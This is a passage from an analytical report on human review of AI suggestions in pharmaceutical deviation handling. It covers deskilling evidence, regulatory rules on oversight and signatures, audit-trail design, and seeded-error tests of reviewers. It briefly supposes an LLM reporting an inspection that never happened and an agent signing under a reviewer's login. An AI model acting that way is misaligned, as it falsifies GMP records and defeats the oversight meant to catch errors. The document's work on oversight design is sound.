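Loss of skill is only one possible explanation for the drop. Total colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London argued in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the heavier workload could have caused the drop. He also doubted that doctors with an average of over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. *Artificial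 Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) points out that the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can affect what they find.

Even with AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the original 28.4%, although that difference could be chance. A change in patients or workload could explain this pattern, but so could a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for.

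The journal later published several letters about the study. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggest that doctors may move their attention to other parts of the job when a tool reliably does one part. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the tool fails or misleads them. They recommend regular practice with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Three of the original researchers replied that their study was hypothesis-generating.

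A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients before AI and 27.2% after its removal. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the increase disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients.

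The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues, who include one of the Polish study's authors, suggest that any loss may be temporary. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) complicates this explanation. At a single centre where half the rooms had AI, detection without it did not decline over three years, although the doctors' growing experience could have hidden a loss. Together, these studies suggest that a large, permanent loss of skill is unlikely, at least over a few years, but that a smaller or temporary one is possible.

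In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found polyps in 39.5% of patients while using AI, up from 31.9%, but kept no clear benefit afterwards. Approving a tool's good suggestions may likewise not be enough to teach new quality staff how to classify deviations.

Spotting a growth on a screen is a different skill from working out why a cold room failed, and nobody seems to have measured skill loss among deviation reviewers. Practice without the tool would still be a useful precaution, and it would take little time. If people at the illustrative site classified 100 of its 2,000 deviations by hand each year, and each took 20 minutes longer, the work would take about 33 extra hours.

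### The power to stop a batch

A quality reviewer has considerable formal authority. American regulations give the quality unit power to reject a batch, and the EU's GMP guidelines require the heads of production and quality control to be independent of each other. The production manager therefore can't order the cold-room reviewer to accept "minor". But both may ultimately report to a site director whose bonus depends on output, and that director may also decide how many reviewers the quality unit can hire.

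FDA has criticised companies whose quality units cannot fully use the authority they formally hold. *FDA warns drugmakers in India, China and the US for GMP issues* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a warning letter to K.C. Pharmaceuticals, a Californian maker of sterile eye drops. In 2024 the company failed three media fills, tests in which staff run the filling process with a nutrient broth to see whether microbes grow, but it kept making and releasing eye drops. FDA had cited similar violations in 2023. FDA concluded that the quality unit "is not able to fully exercise its authority and/or responsibilities" and told the company to give the unit appropriate authority and sufficient resources.

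The letter is not about AI, and Eglovitch doesn't say whether anyone in the quality unit tried and failed to stop the releases. The account does show that FDA judges authority partly by what a company does, and that it treats resources as part of the same problem. At Safrel Pharmaceuticals, another company in Eglovitch's report, the quality unit did not oversee suppliers or contract manufacturers at all. Giving such a unit an AI tool with an "approve" button would not create that oversight.

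An AI suggestion can also make it harder for an individual to refuse. Allan Tucker of Brunel University, also quoted by the Science Media Centre, suggested that an expert could see agreeing with an AI as less risky than overruling it and having to defend that decision after a mistake. This fear is reasonable. If reviewers at the illustrative site catch half of the tool's 80 errors and wrongly overturn 1% of its 1,920 correct suggestions, they override it 59 times a year, 40 times correctly and 19 times wrongly.

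A manager who examines only the overrides will find that about a third of them were wrong. The manager won't see the reviewers who accept everything or the 40 errors that reviewers missed, some of which may be the most dangerous decisions of the year. If the company wants people to refuse bad suggestions, it has to examine a sample of acceptances just as closely.

A refusal should also be judged by what the reviewer knew at the time. Suppose she holds the vials for three days and a laboratory then finds that the medicine survived 11 °C. She was still right to hold them, because nobody had that result when she decided. If her manager calls the delay her mistake, her colleagues may become less willing to refuse.

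To protect refusals, a company should let only the quality unit lift a hold, keep production targets from affecting reviewers' pay or appraisals, and require anyone who presses a reviewer to change a decision to do so in writing. The EU's 2019 directive on whistleblowers protects people who report breaches of medicines law, but a reviewer who holds a batch while she looks for data is doing her job rather than reporting a breach, so her everyday protection comes mainly from the company's own rules and the behaviour of its managers.

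### When data protection law treats human involvement as real

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company can't avoid this restriction just by having an employee sign each decision. Oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and the person responsible must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines don't set a minimum time, but a reviewer can't consider all the relevant data in 1.2 seconds.

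In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case began when a woman who had been refused a bank loan asked the German credit agency SCHUFA about the score it had given her. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal.

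The judgment focuses on how much the software's output determines the result, regardless of who signs off. This is the right focus, but how often reviewers agree with the software is a poor measure of its influence, because even a perfect reviewer would nearly always agree with a tool that is nearly always right.

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly defines a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it.

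These rules seldom apply directly to deviations, because classifying a fault in a cold room is not a decision about a person. They could apply if an AI tool identified a technician's error as the root cause and the company disciplined the technician on that basis. The manager who approved the finding would then need the authority, competence and information to reject it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

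The EU AI Act has the most explicit legal rule on refusing an AI's output, but the rule covers only systems the Act classifies as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capabilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to stop the system safely. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

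The Act is again weakest on time, because it does not specify whether "support" includes enough hours to do the work. An override button satisfies much of Article 14's wording even if reviewers have good reason never to press it, so the duty on the employer matters.

Most manufacturing quality tools appear to fall outside the Act's high-risk category. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses such as employment, education and credit assessment, or because it is part of a product covered by certain EU product safety laws, such as those on medical devices. The National Law Review gives examples of both. Annex III doesn't mention classifying manufacturing faults, and the Act's list of product safety laws doesn't include the EU's law on medicines. A tool that proposes a severity class for the cold-room deviation is therefore probably not high-risk,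 although a wrong answer could harm patients.

Whether an AI tool is classified as high-risk depends on its purpose. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) describes draft guidance that the European Commission issued in June. Under that draft, a company cannot take a system out of the high-risk category by adding a human reviewer, because human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

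Annex III covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance, so software that used AI to rate deviation reviewers might be high-risk even though the deviation classifier is not. According to Osborne Clarke, the draft guidance would also treat several connected AI systems as one in some circumstances, and a single module with a listed use would then make the whole system high-risk. A drug company should check whether either rule applies before adding AI ratings of its staff to its eQMS.

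The EU has postponed the high-risk duties through an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. Many older articles give the original start date of 2 August 2026. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems (those on the Annex III list). For AI embedded in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, the European leasing federation. Until then, and for tools outside the high-risk category, a quality reviewer's right to overrule the software comes from GMP rules and her employer's procedures.

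## Signatures and audit trails

Suppose the cold-room reviewer overrules the tool and changes "minor" to "major", and two years later an inspector asks how the site reached that decision. The site must answer from her signature and the audit trail, the automatic, time-stamped log of who created, changed or approved a record. Regulators designed the rules for both when people wrote the records, so the rules are better for establishing who signed a text than who or what wrote it.

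### What a signature has to carry

eCFR's *Part 11* (1997) contains the American rules, which the industry calls 21 CFR Part 11. If a company meets their conditions, FDA treats an electronic signature as equivalent to a handwritten one. The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011) has a shorter list of requirements for signatures, and the 2025 draft revision from PIC/S would bring it closer to the American one.

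| | Part 11 (in force) | Annex 11 (in force) | Annex 11 (2025 draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer | Printed name | Not in the signature clause, but systems should record who confirms data | Full name, username and, where applicable, role |
| Time | Date and time | Date and time | Date, time and, where needed, time zone |
| Meaning of the signature | Required, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship | Not mentioned | The system asks for it, where applicable |
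| Link to the record | Nobody can cut out, copy or transfer the signature by ordinary means | Permanent | Permanent, and a record that someone changes after signing appears unsigned |
| Reason for changing data | Not mentioned | The company should document it | The system asks for it automatically |

In May 2026, Ireland's medicines regulator still listed the new Annex 11 and its companion, Chapter 4 on documentation, as drafts (HPRA, 2026). *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years* reports that the inspectors' work plan scheduled the final text of Chapter 4 for the end of 2026. The 2011 versions apply until the Commission replaces them.

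Under Part 11, a signature belongs to one individual, and nobody else may use it. An agent that logged in as the reviewer and signed for her would break this rule. Even an agent that only edited text under her login would make the audit trail inaccurate, because the log would list its edits as hers. The agent needs its own account without signing rights.

Part 11 also makes it fairly quick to sign many records. Someone who signs several in one session must enter every part of the signature the first time, usually a username and password, but only the password after that. A reviewer could sign forty deviations this way in a few minutes. Retyping the password confirms who is signing, but it doesn't slow her down enough to make her read each record.

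The audit-trail rules have a gap where AI is concerned, because they focus on what people do. Part 11 requires a log of "operator entries and actions", and the draft Annex 11 a log of "all manual user interactions". A class that an AI tool writes into a field is arguably neither. What the log contains may then depend on how the software displays the suggestion:

- If the tool writes "minor" into the class field and the reviewer replaces it, the log keeps the old and new values. Under the draft, the system also asks her why she made the change.
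- If the tool shows "minor" in a side panel and she types "major" into an empty field, the log contains only "major".
- If an investigator pastes in text from a chatbot in another window, the log shows him as the source of every word.

A site could plausibly defend all three under the audit-trail rules, although only the first leaves evidence of what the tool proposed.

Even then, the draft requires a reason only when somebody changes a value, so a reviewer who accepts "minor" doesn't have to explain anything. The draft's instructions for checking audit trails also focus on changes, and describe verifying the reason for each one as "a key element". If nobody changed a wrong suggestion, the audit trail contains no recorded reason to check. This is another argument for requiring a reason whenever a reviewer chooses the lower class.

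### Who wrote a sentence that nobody changed

Inspectors judge records by the ALCOA data integrity principles: attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. According to *The Evolution of ALCOA*, the acronym began in the 1990s as a memory aid for FDA inspectors. ALCOA+ adds complete, consistent, enduring and available. PIC/S's 2025 draft *Chapter 4* adds traceable and uses the name ALCOA++.

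AI-written text is nearly always legible but harder to attribute. If a tool drafts the sentence "The excursion had no impact on product quality", and the investigator and reviewer both leave it unchanged, the sentence was written by a tool that can't be held responsible for it.

In a GMP record, an author's name shows where the text came from and who vouches for it. When a person writes the text, one name does both. When the tool writes a sentence, the record needs three entries: the tool and version that generated it, the investigator who ran the tool and submitted the text, and the reviewer who approved it. The investigator should sign as the author, and he also counts as the author under separation of duties. The draft Chapter 4 supports naming the tool as well, because under the draft it should be possible to identify "the individual or the system that performed the task". The draft also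 makes the company accountable for the integrity of records that AI produces.

An LLM might report an observation that nobody made, such as "The technician inspected the door gasket and found it intact", because many deviation reports contain something similar. If no technician inspected the gasket, the sentence is false regardless of who it is attributed to or who signs it. Under the European Commission's *Chapter 4* (2011), staff should record each action when they take it. The note the technician made at the time is therefore the original record, and the AI's summary is a later document based on it. The eQMS should keep the note beside the summary so that a reviewer can see which observations somebody actually made.

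In *A-SAW*, Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider (2026) propose a method, developed at a large industrial software organisation, for recording authorship in software design documents. An agent writes the first draft, and a table in the document names the agent until a practitioner has reviewed and signed the text. The table then carries the practitioner's name, and the signature transfers responsibility. A revision history lists every change between draft and approval, including which reviewer asked for it, so readers can distinguish human changes from the agent's first draft.

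A drug company could usefully copy the revision history, but it should keep the agent's name in the table next to the practitioner's, so that someone who reads only the table knows an agent wrote the draft. Under GMP, signing also doesn't quite transfer responsibility, because the tool never had any and the company stays accountable whoever signs. The signature makes a named person inside the company answerable for the text.

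It is unclear how well the revision history works, because the 13 agent-written documents that Klatt and colleagues scored were unreviewed first drafts. They also interviewed 13 practitioners who had each generated and reviewed a draft in a 30-minute exercise. One felt no ownership of the result because "I just clicked and asked the question". Nine found or suspected at least one error, and nine accepted the output largely as it stood, so at least five did both. Several blamed the time limit and their unfamiliarity with the feature. Those are fair explanations, but reviewers in a drug plant also run short of time. If those five had signed their drafts, their signatures would have looked the same as those of people who had checked every line.

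### What to keep from one decision

Neither Part 11 nor the current EU texts list what a company must keep when a person decides on an AI suggestion. Under the current Chapter 4, companies should treat all data on which they base quality decisions as raw data, which arguably includes a suggestion that a reviewer accepted. The draft Chapter 4 describes a contemporaneous record as one that shows what somebody decided and why, including "what influenced the decision at that time". That wording would also cover a suggestion that the reviewer read and overruled. In some cases, draft Annex 22 would add records of the review itself.

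For the cold-room deviation, a full record could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | The technician's description from 06:20, the temperature log, the product and batch number, and version 7 of the classification procedure |
| Model and prompt | The exact model version, version 12 of the prompt, and the date of the document index that the tool searched |
| Original suggestion | 08:50: "Minor. Three similar excursions in this room, all minor, no product harmed. No root-cause investigation needed." |
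| Evidence shown | The three earlier deviation records and the current product's stability file, in the versions on the screen |
| Response and reason | Modify. "The earlier cases involved another product. We have no data above 8 °C for this one." |
| Exact edits | Class: minor → major. Deletion: the tool's whole rationale. Addition: two sentences on the missing data and the need for an investigation |
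| Final text | The complete description, class and rationale as approved |
| Signature | Ingrid Baumann, quality unit, 09:25 CET, "approval of severity class", with a permanent link to the final text |

The record should also include any provisional class the reviewer entered before seeing the suggestion, because it shows whether the tool changed her mind. The software should store all this as searchable fields, not screenshots. It should also prevent the AI tool from filling in the reason field, because an LLM can write a plausible justification for her change that may not be her own.

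An inspector with this record can see that the tool relied on cases involving another medicine, that the reviewer noticed this, and that the reviewer based the decision on the missing stability data. If the site keeps only the final text, the inspector sees "major", a sound rationale and a signature. That record would look the same if the tool had proposed "major", so nobody could tell that the tool had made a mistake.

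Keeping only the final texts does more harm when a reviewer accepts a wrong class. Suppose the site discovers after a year that its tool ignores which product was affected. With full records, it can search for every deviation in which the tool cited cases about a different product. If there are 60, and a proper check takes 30 minutes, rechecking them takes 30 hours. With only the final texts, the site can't tell which classifications the fault affected. It might have to recheck all 1,500 deviations classed as minor that year, which would take 750 hours.

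The entries for the index date and the evidence help a site find the cause of an error. In Kayla Britt's example of the out-of-date procedure, a log of what the tool retrieved would have saved the quality team several days.

Saving the model's output is more reliable than running the model again later, because the answer may differ and the supplier may have withdrawn that version. Manufacturers in the EU must keep batch documentation for at least five years after the Qualified Person certifies the batch or one year after the batch expires, whichever is later. Few companies can count on a supplier to keep a hosted model available for that long, and a few pages of text cost almost nothing to store.

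### What a signature can't show

Part 11 mainly protects against forgery and denial. It requires controls that keep signers from easily disowning a record, and written policies that hold people accountable for what they do under their signatures. A reviewer who accepts an AI's suggestion of "minor" within a minute can meet every requirement. Her name, the time, the meaning "review" and the link to the record are all genuine, but they don't show whether she checked the suggestion before signing.

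Giving the signature a more specific meaning might help a little. Part 11 gives "review" and "approval" only as examples, so a site could have the reviewer sign the statement "I compared the product in the tank with the products in the cited cases". That is harder to sign absent-mindedly than "reviewed", though this may wear off after a few dozen signatures.

The software could also log which sources the reviewer opened and for how long. ISO's *Health informatics* (2026), a draft international standard, provides a precedent from healthcare, where its audit trails for electronic health records cover reading a record as well as changing it. The draft Annex 11 would require logging logins and logouts, but it doesn't clearly require logging every document a user opens.

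A log of review times and opened files is better evidence that a check was missed than that one took place. If the suggestion and its three cited cases come to 3,000 words and the reviewer approves after 20 seconds, she hasn't read them. Approval after 20 minutes doesn't prove that she has, because she may have spent the time on something else. An unopened stability file is a warning sign, but she may have looked up the same product the day before and remembered that there were no data. Treating every unopened file as a failure would therefore sometimes penalise the most knowledgeable reviewers.

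The log also becomes less informative once people know that managers judge them by it. Suppose half of all reviews are careful, and reviewers open the stability file in 95% of careful reviews and 10% of careless ones. If the file was opened, there is about a 90% chance that the review was careful. If the site starts scoring staff on whether they open the file, careless reviewers will soon learn to click on it. Once they do so 90% of the time, that chance falls to 51%.

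Staff may reasonably object that logging their viewing times is surveillance. The times show who reads slowly and who takes breaks, and a manager can use them to detect rushed work or, just as easily, to emphasise speed, as Cigna's scorecards did. A site that logs viewing should tell its reviewers, use individual logs only to investigate specific errors, and keep them out of appraisals. It can still use combined figures to improve the screen, for example when hardly anyone opens an important link.

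If the reviewer has to name the document that covers this product above 8 °C on the approval screen, her answer is better evidence than a log showing that the file was open for four minutes. The system records the answer under her name, and a colleague can compare it with the stability file. She could still guess, but anyone who checked would see if she was wrong.

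## Checking reviewers and suggestions across many cases

A reviewer who sees one suggestion at a time can miss a fault that is obvious across a few hundred. Sachin Bhandari gave an example in Pharmaceutical Online in November 2026. An AI tool that had learned from a sterile manufacturing site's records underrated deviations at a packaging site, because it rated a deviation low or medium when the description lacked familiar words such as "sterile". The quality team found each rating plausible and approved it. Bhandari and the client noticed the problem only when they compared a few months of results and saw that the tool had never rated a deviation at the packaging site as high-risk.

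This takes months because a short run of deviations with none at high risk could easily be chance. If 10% of the company's deviations are high risk, the chance that 12 in a row from one site include none is 0.9¹², or 28%. For 60 in a row, it is about 0.2%. Even a run of 60 is only a reason to open some of the records, since a packaging site may really have fewer serious events than a sterile plant.

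A company can make the same comparison by product, shift, reviewer or model version. It should choose the important comparisons in advance. If it makes 100 comparisons and flags every result that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, it can expect about five flags even when there are no real differences.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also warns that people reviewing AI outputs miss patterns in the errors, and concludes that people should supervise agents while the agents work. Live supervision would probably not have helped at the packaging site, because each case looked fine at the time.

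### Review figures and their blind spots

Draft Annex 22 would have some companies monitor how consistent their reviewers are. An eQMS can calculate several figures for this from its log, but each figure can have either a reassuring or a worrying explanation.

| Figure | Reassuring explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate rises | The tool makes fewer errors | Reviewers have stopped checking |
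| Edit rate rises | Reviewers are fixing errors | They fix the wording and leave the errors in |
| Rejection rate rises | Reviewers refuse more bad suggestions | The tool has got worse, or reviewers dislike its style |
| Review time falls | Reviewers know where to look | They no longer open the evidence |
| Reviewers rarely disagree | They all judge well | They all accept what the tool proposes |
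| Few errors come to light later | Few got through | Nobody has looked for them |

Figures for individual reviewers are also noisy, so a manager could single out someone who was only unlucky. Suppose ten people at the illustrative site each review 200 deviations a year. The tool is wrong in an average of about eight of each person's cases, and every reviewer has a one-in-three chance of catching each error. Each reviewer then has about a 7% chance of making no corrections all year, so there is about an even chance that at least one of the ten will make none.

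*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends examining the quality of overrides, how often reviewers escalate cases, near misses, and whether reviewers could change outcomes. The quality of overrides is a better measure than their number, because fixing twenty commas can produce the same edit rate as correcting twenty severity classes. A site could count only edits to important fields, such as the severity class or the root cause, and have someone check a sample of them.

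Errors found later are the most direct evidence, but they are a biased sample because a site may never investigate a major deviation that a reviewer accepted as "minor". Recent months also tend to look better than they were because their errors have had less time to surface. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which covers AI-generated R&D work, suggests tracking defects in randomly selected outputs. The company would record what kind of human review each output received and report the time to discovery by severity. Random selection is important because it includes cases that nobody had a reason to reopen.

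### When corrections fall to zero

In O'Connell's interview, Brice Dreamer warns that a correction rate of zero can mean either a better tool or reviewers who have stopped checking, but it is easy to apply this warning too early. If reviewers at the illustrative site catch a third of the tool's 80 errors, they make about 27 corrections a year. At that rate, the chance of a week without corrections is about 58%, so one is normal. The chance of a quarter without corrections is about 0.1%, so if one occurs, something has almost certainly changed.

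A site can check its reviewers and the AI's suggestions by planting some errors for reviewers to catch and by having other people classify a sample of the accepted cases again.

- If the tool has improved, reviewers still catch the planted errors, and the second look finds few mistakes.
- If reviewers have stopped checking, they miss the planted errors, and the second look finds mistakes in about 4% of cases, the tool's usual error rate.
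- If both have happened, reviewers miss the planted errors but the second look finds little. The records are accurate for now, but the site has lost its safeguard against the tool's next fault.

### How many errors to plant

A seeded case is a case with a known error, placed among real ones to measure whether reviewers catch it. If reviewers catch 90% of such errors, the chance that they catch 29 out of 29 is

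0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047.

Reviewers with a catch rate of 90% or lower would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 29 cases, so catching them all supports a catch rate above 90% with 95% confidence. If they miss one, the site needs 46 cases in total to support the same conclusion.

Catching all 29 errors is a severe test for an individual reviewer. Someone who catches 95% of errors has only a 23% chance of passing, so a site that required this would fail most of its good reviewers. A much smaller test, with ten errors, can identify serious problems. A reviewer who catches a third of errors will catch five or fewer of the ten about 92% of the time, while one who catches 90% will do that badly about once in 600 tests.

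Pooling 29 cases across a team measures only the team's average, so one careless reviewer could go unnoticed. But planting 29 wrong suggestions for each of five reviewers would add 145 a year at the illustrative site, raising the share of suggestions that are wrong from 4% to about 10%. People find common errors more easily than rare ones, so the test might overstate how well reviewers do in ordinary work.

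The site must also include correct suggestions and count how many the reviewers wrongly change, because a person who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, use a standard measure that combines the two:

*d*′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate).

*z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A reviewer who catches 50% of errors and wrongly changes 5% of correct suggestions has a *d*′ of about 1.65. So does one who catches 79% and wrongly changes 20%. They are equally good at telling right from wrong suggestions, but the second is more willing to change them. At the illustrative site, the second reviewer would make 384 unnecessary changes a year, compared with 96 for the first. Whether catching more errors justifies the extra changes depends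 on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Training in how to spot errors would be the wrong response, because the reviewers don't differ in skill.

Measuring *d*′ precisely takes many cases. Gan and Gan estimate that testing a reviewer at this level on 100 wrong and 100 correct suggestions gives a standard error of about 0.25, so the true value could easily be 1.2 or 2.1. A site would normally have to pool results from several reviewers.

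They also recommend testing the same people with and without the tool, and scoring the tool alone on the same cases. If reviewers classify 80% of the cases correctly on their own but only 40% when the screen shows a wrong class, the suggestion is misleading them. Changing the screen is then more likely to help than a course on deviations.

### How drug makers test vial inspectors

Drug manufacturers already use known defects to test human inspectors. They must inspect every vial of an injectable medicine for particles, cracks and other visible defects. USP's *Visual Inspection of Injections* describes this inspection as probabilistic, with the chance of detection varying by product and particle.

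FDA's *Inspection of Injectable Products for Visible Particulates* (2021), a draft guidance, recommends qualifying inspectors on a mixture of good and defective units. Defective units should typically make up no more than 10–20% of the set, and inspectors should not know which units are defective. FDA also wants the quality unit to control the sets so that nobody can manipulate the results.

Industry practices are more specific. In *Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use*, Posset, Krumbein and colleagues (2025) recommend that new inspectors be required to find every critical defect and a preset share of major ones. They suggest that inspectors wrongly reject no more than perhaps 5–10% of good units and requalify at least once a year. Pass marks have varied. PharmTech (2010) called an 85% detection rate for known defects very good.

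A badly balanced test set can make a pass mark meaningless. In *Comparing visual inspection methods for parenteral products in hospital pharmacy*, operators needed 33 correct answers on 41 vials. Of these vials, 34 represented defects and only five were filled, defect-free products. If the score counted only whether operators correctly accepted or rejected each vial, someone who rejected all 41 would have passed. A test for deviation reviewers that consisted mostly of wrong suggestions would have the same weakness.

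#### The Knapp test

The Knapp test, which goes back to Knapp and Kushner (1980), in *Generalized Methodology For Evaluation of Parenteral Inspection Procedures*, compares an inspection machine with human inspectors. It takes into account that people catch some defects nearly every time and others only occasionally:

1. Several people inspect the same vials repeatedly. If five people inspect each vial ten times, it gets 50 inspections.
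2. The share of inspections in which they reject a vial is its detection rate.
3. Vials with a rate of 70% or more are in the reject zone. Those between 30% and 70% are in the gray zone, and those below 30% are in the acceptance zone.
4. The machine inspects the same vials at least ten times. It has to detect those in the human reject zone at least as well, on average, as the people did.

Suppose three vials are in the reject zone, and people detect them 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, an average of 80%. The machine detects them 100%, 95% and 60% of the time, an average of 85%, so it passes. A3P (2023), from an association of drug-industry professionals, explains that the third vial still counts even though the machine detects it less than 70% of the time. Reliably detecting a vial that people had placed in the gray or acceptance zone does not raise the machine's score.

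A site could calculate similar rates by giving ten reviewers the same planted errors. It would need many reviewers because a person can inspect the same vial repeatedly without recognizing it but will probably remember a deviation. If nine of the ten catch a wrong batch number, missing it is a fair reason to question a reviewer's work. But when only five catch a misread procedure, one person's result on that case is weak evidence of how well they review.

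The zones should not determine which errors matter, however. Concentrating on the reject zone makes some sense for vials, because FDA wants any visible particles left at release to be close to the limit of what people can see. But an error in a deviation can be hard to notice and still be very dangerous. If only two of the ten reviewers notice that the cold-room suggestion relies on another medicine, the case falls in the acceptance zone, and a comparison limited to the reject zone would leave it out.

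### Making the test realistic

Planted errors are often too easy to find. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), researchers inserted 100 errors into scientific papers to test AI reviewers, and the models found the first set so easily that the test was useless. To make the errors harder to find, the researchers had to delete text as well as insert mistakes. In one paper, they removed the sentence explaining how a key measure was calculated. A drug factory should also test its reviewers with omissions, for example by removing the inspection of the other cold rooms from a CAPA plan.

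The best source of seeded cases is probably the tool's own past errors, but even they measure only how well reviewers detect the kinds of error they contain, as Gan and Gan point out. For example, catching 29 suggestions based on the wrong product does not show how reviewers would handle contamination.

The test set also needs checking. *Development of an Adaptable Qualification Test Set* (van den Born-Bondt, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a Dutch hospital pharmacy that had tested inspectors on vials rejected during production. Some inspectors could not find defects that were supposed to be there, and found others in vials marked as good. The particles might have dissolved in storage, or handling might have damaged good vials, so nobody could tell whether the inspectors or the labels were right. The pharmacy then made its own set with stable defects and had two qualified people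 confirm every vial. The correct answer for a planted deviation can also change. If a laboratory later shows that the medicine in the tank tolerates 11 °C, "minor" may become the correct answer.

### Reviewers who know they are being tested

People may work harder when they suspect a test. The Dutch inspectors wanted codes they could not see or memorise, so van den Born-Bondt and colleagues marked the vials with ink visible only under ultraviolet light. Posset and colleagues doubt that an exam can reproduce end-of-shift fatigue, because nervousness counteracts it. They argue that proper breaks should prevent this fatigue anyway, with a goal of at least five minutes of rest after 30 minutes of inspection. Breaks may prevent fatigue in vial inspection, but few companies set comparable limits for approving documents.

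Mixing planted cases into ordinary work gives a more realistic result than an annual exam. The site should tell reviewers that it does this, but not when. If that makes them more careful with every case, that is a benefit, but the measured catch rate will then hold only while the testing continues. Results should lead to feedback and practice before they affect anyone's appraisal, or reviewers will have a reason to warn each other about the planted cases.

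### Keeping planted cases out of real records

A planted deviation in the live eQMS would be a false GMP record. It could distort the site's trends, hold up a real batch, or send a technician to repair a cold room that never failed. Anthropic's method of swapping the text of a real request avoids inventing an event, but in a drug plant, a real deviation could be given the wrong class if the software failed to intercept the reviewer's answer.

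A safer design uses altered copies of closed deviations. These are kept in a separate test database that feeds the same review queue. The reviewer sees the usual screen, but nothing she does with a test case can change a batch record. After she responds, the software tells her that it was a test and shows her any error she missed. The results go into a separate log, and someone outside the review team keeps the answer key.

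For this to work, the test database also needs believable batch numbers, inventory entries and stability files, since a dead link would reveal the test. Building these records takes time. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a similar difficulty for regulators, who must weigh simple checklists that may not work against tests that take many resources. For a small site, an announced exercise with ten cases twice a year would take fewer resources and still be much better than a checklist.

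### A second review of accepted suggestions

Random second reviews can find errors that nobody thought to plant. In vial inspection, after staff have inspected every vial, the quality unit commonly takes a sample of 200 to 500, which PharmTech describes as a check on whether the full inspection has completely broken down. *Science-Based Risk Assessment for the Categorization of Visual Inspection Defects* explains that the limits for such samples differ by class of defect. A site reviewing deviations could similarly tolerate a few in its sample that were classed as more serious than they were, but investigate every major deviation that a reviewer had accepted as minor.

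Suppose reviewers at the illustrative site correct 27 wrong suggestions in a year and accept 1,973 suggestions, 53 of which are wrong. A second person classifies a random 200 of the accepted cases and finds five errors. Scaled up to all 1,973, that suggests about 49 missed errors, and the estimated catch rate is

27 / (27 + 49) ≈ 36%.

This is close to the true rate of about a third. But with five errors found in a sample of 200, the 95% confidence interval for missed errors runs from 16 to 113, so the catch rate could be anywhere from 19% to 63%. The sample rules out a catch rate of 90%, which may be all management needs to know, but it can't show whether a new screen has raised the rate from 35% to 45%.

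To avoid anchoring, second reviewers should start from the technician's original description, without seeing the tool's suggestion or the first reviewer's decision. A reviewer who knew packaging and worked this way might have caught the tool's low ratings one at a time.

The second reviewer can also be wrong. If she misclassifies 5% of the cases that the first reviewer got right, she will produce about ten false disagreements in a sample of 200, twice as many as the five real errors. A third person has to settle the disagreements before the site calculates an error rate. If each second review takes 30 minutes, the sample takes 100 hours. A site with little time could sample more heavily from the 300 deviations in which a product left its approved conditions, but it would then have to weight the results before estimating a rate for the whole site.

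### Human review as a control that needs validation

In November 2026, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, including staff at AstraZeneca, IQVIA and NVIDIA, published a framework in *VITAL* for deciding how much evidence a company needs before it relies on an AI agent. They wrote it for clinical development, but its treatment of human review applies equally well to a drug plant. A company first assesses the risk of the use before any controls are applied. Human review is one of those controls, and the company has to validate it as part of the workflow rather than assume that having a reviewer makes the use low-risk.

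Burugupalli and colleagues set conditions for effective oversight that resemble those for meaningful review, but they also stress where the approval step falls in the workflow. A reviewer at the end may be unable to see that the agent failed to retrieve a document much earlier, while one at the beginning has little control over what the agent does next. To validate the cold-room review, a site could make the tool retrieve the wrong product's stability data and test whether reviewers notice while they can still stop the vials.

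The framework scores risk by multiplying a base score for the agent's autonomy, from 1 to 10, by factors for reversibility, transparency and patient impact. A tool that makes recommendations scores 5. If the severity classifier gets the middle-low value of 1.25 on all three factors, its score is

5 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 9.8,

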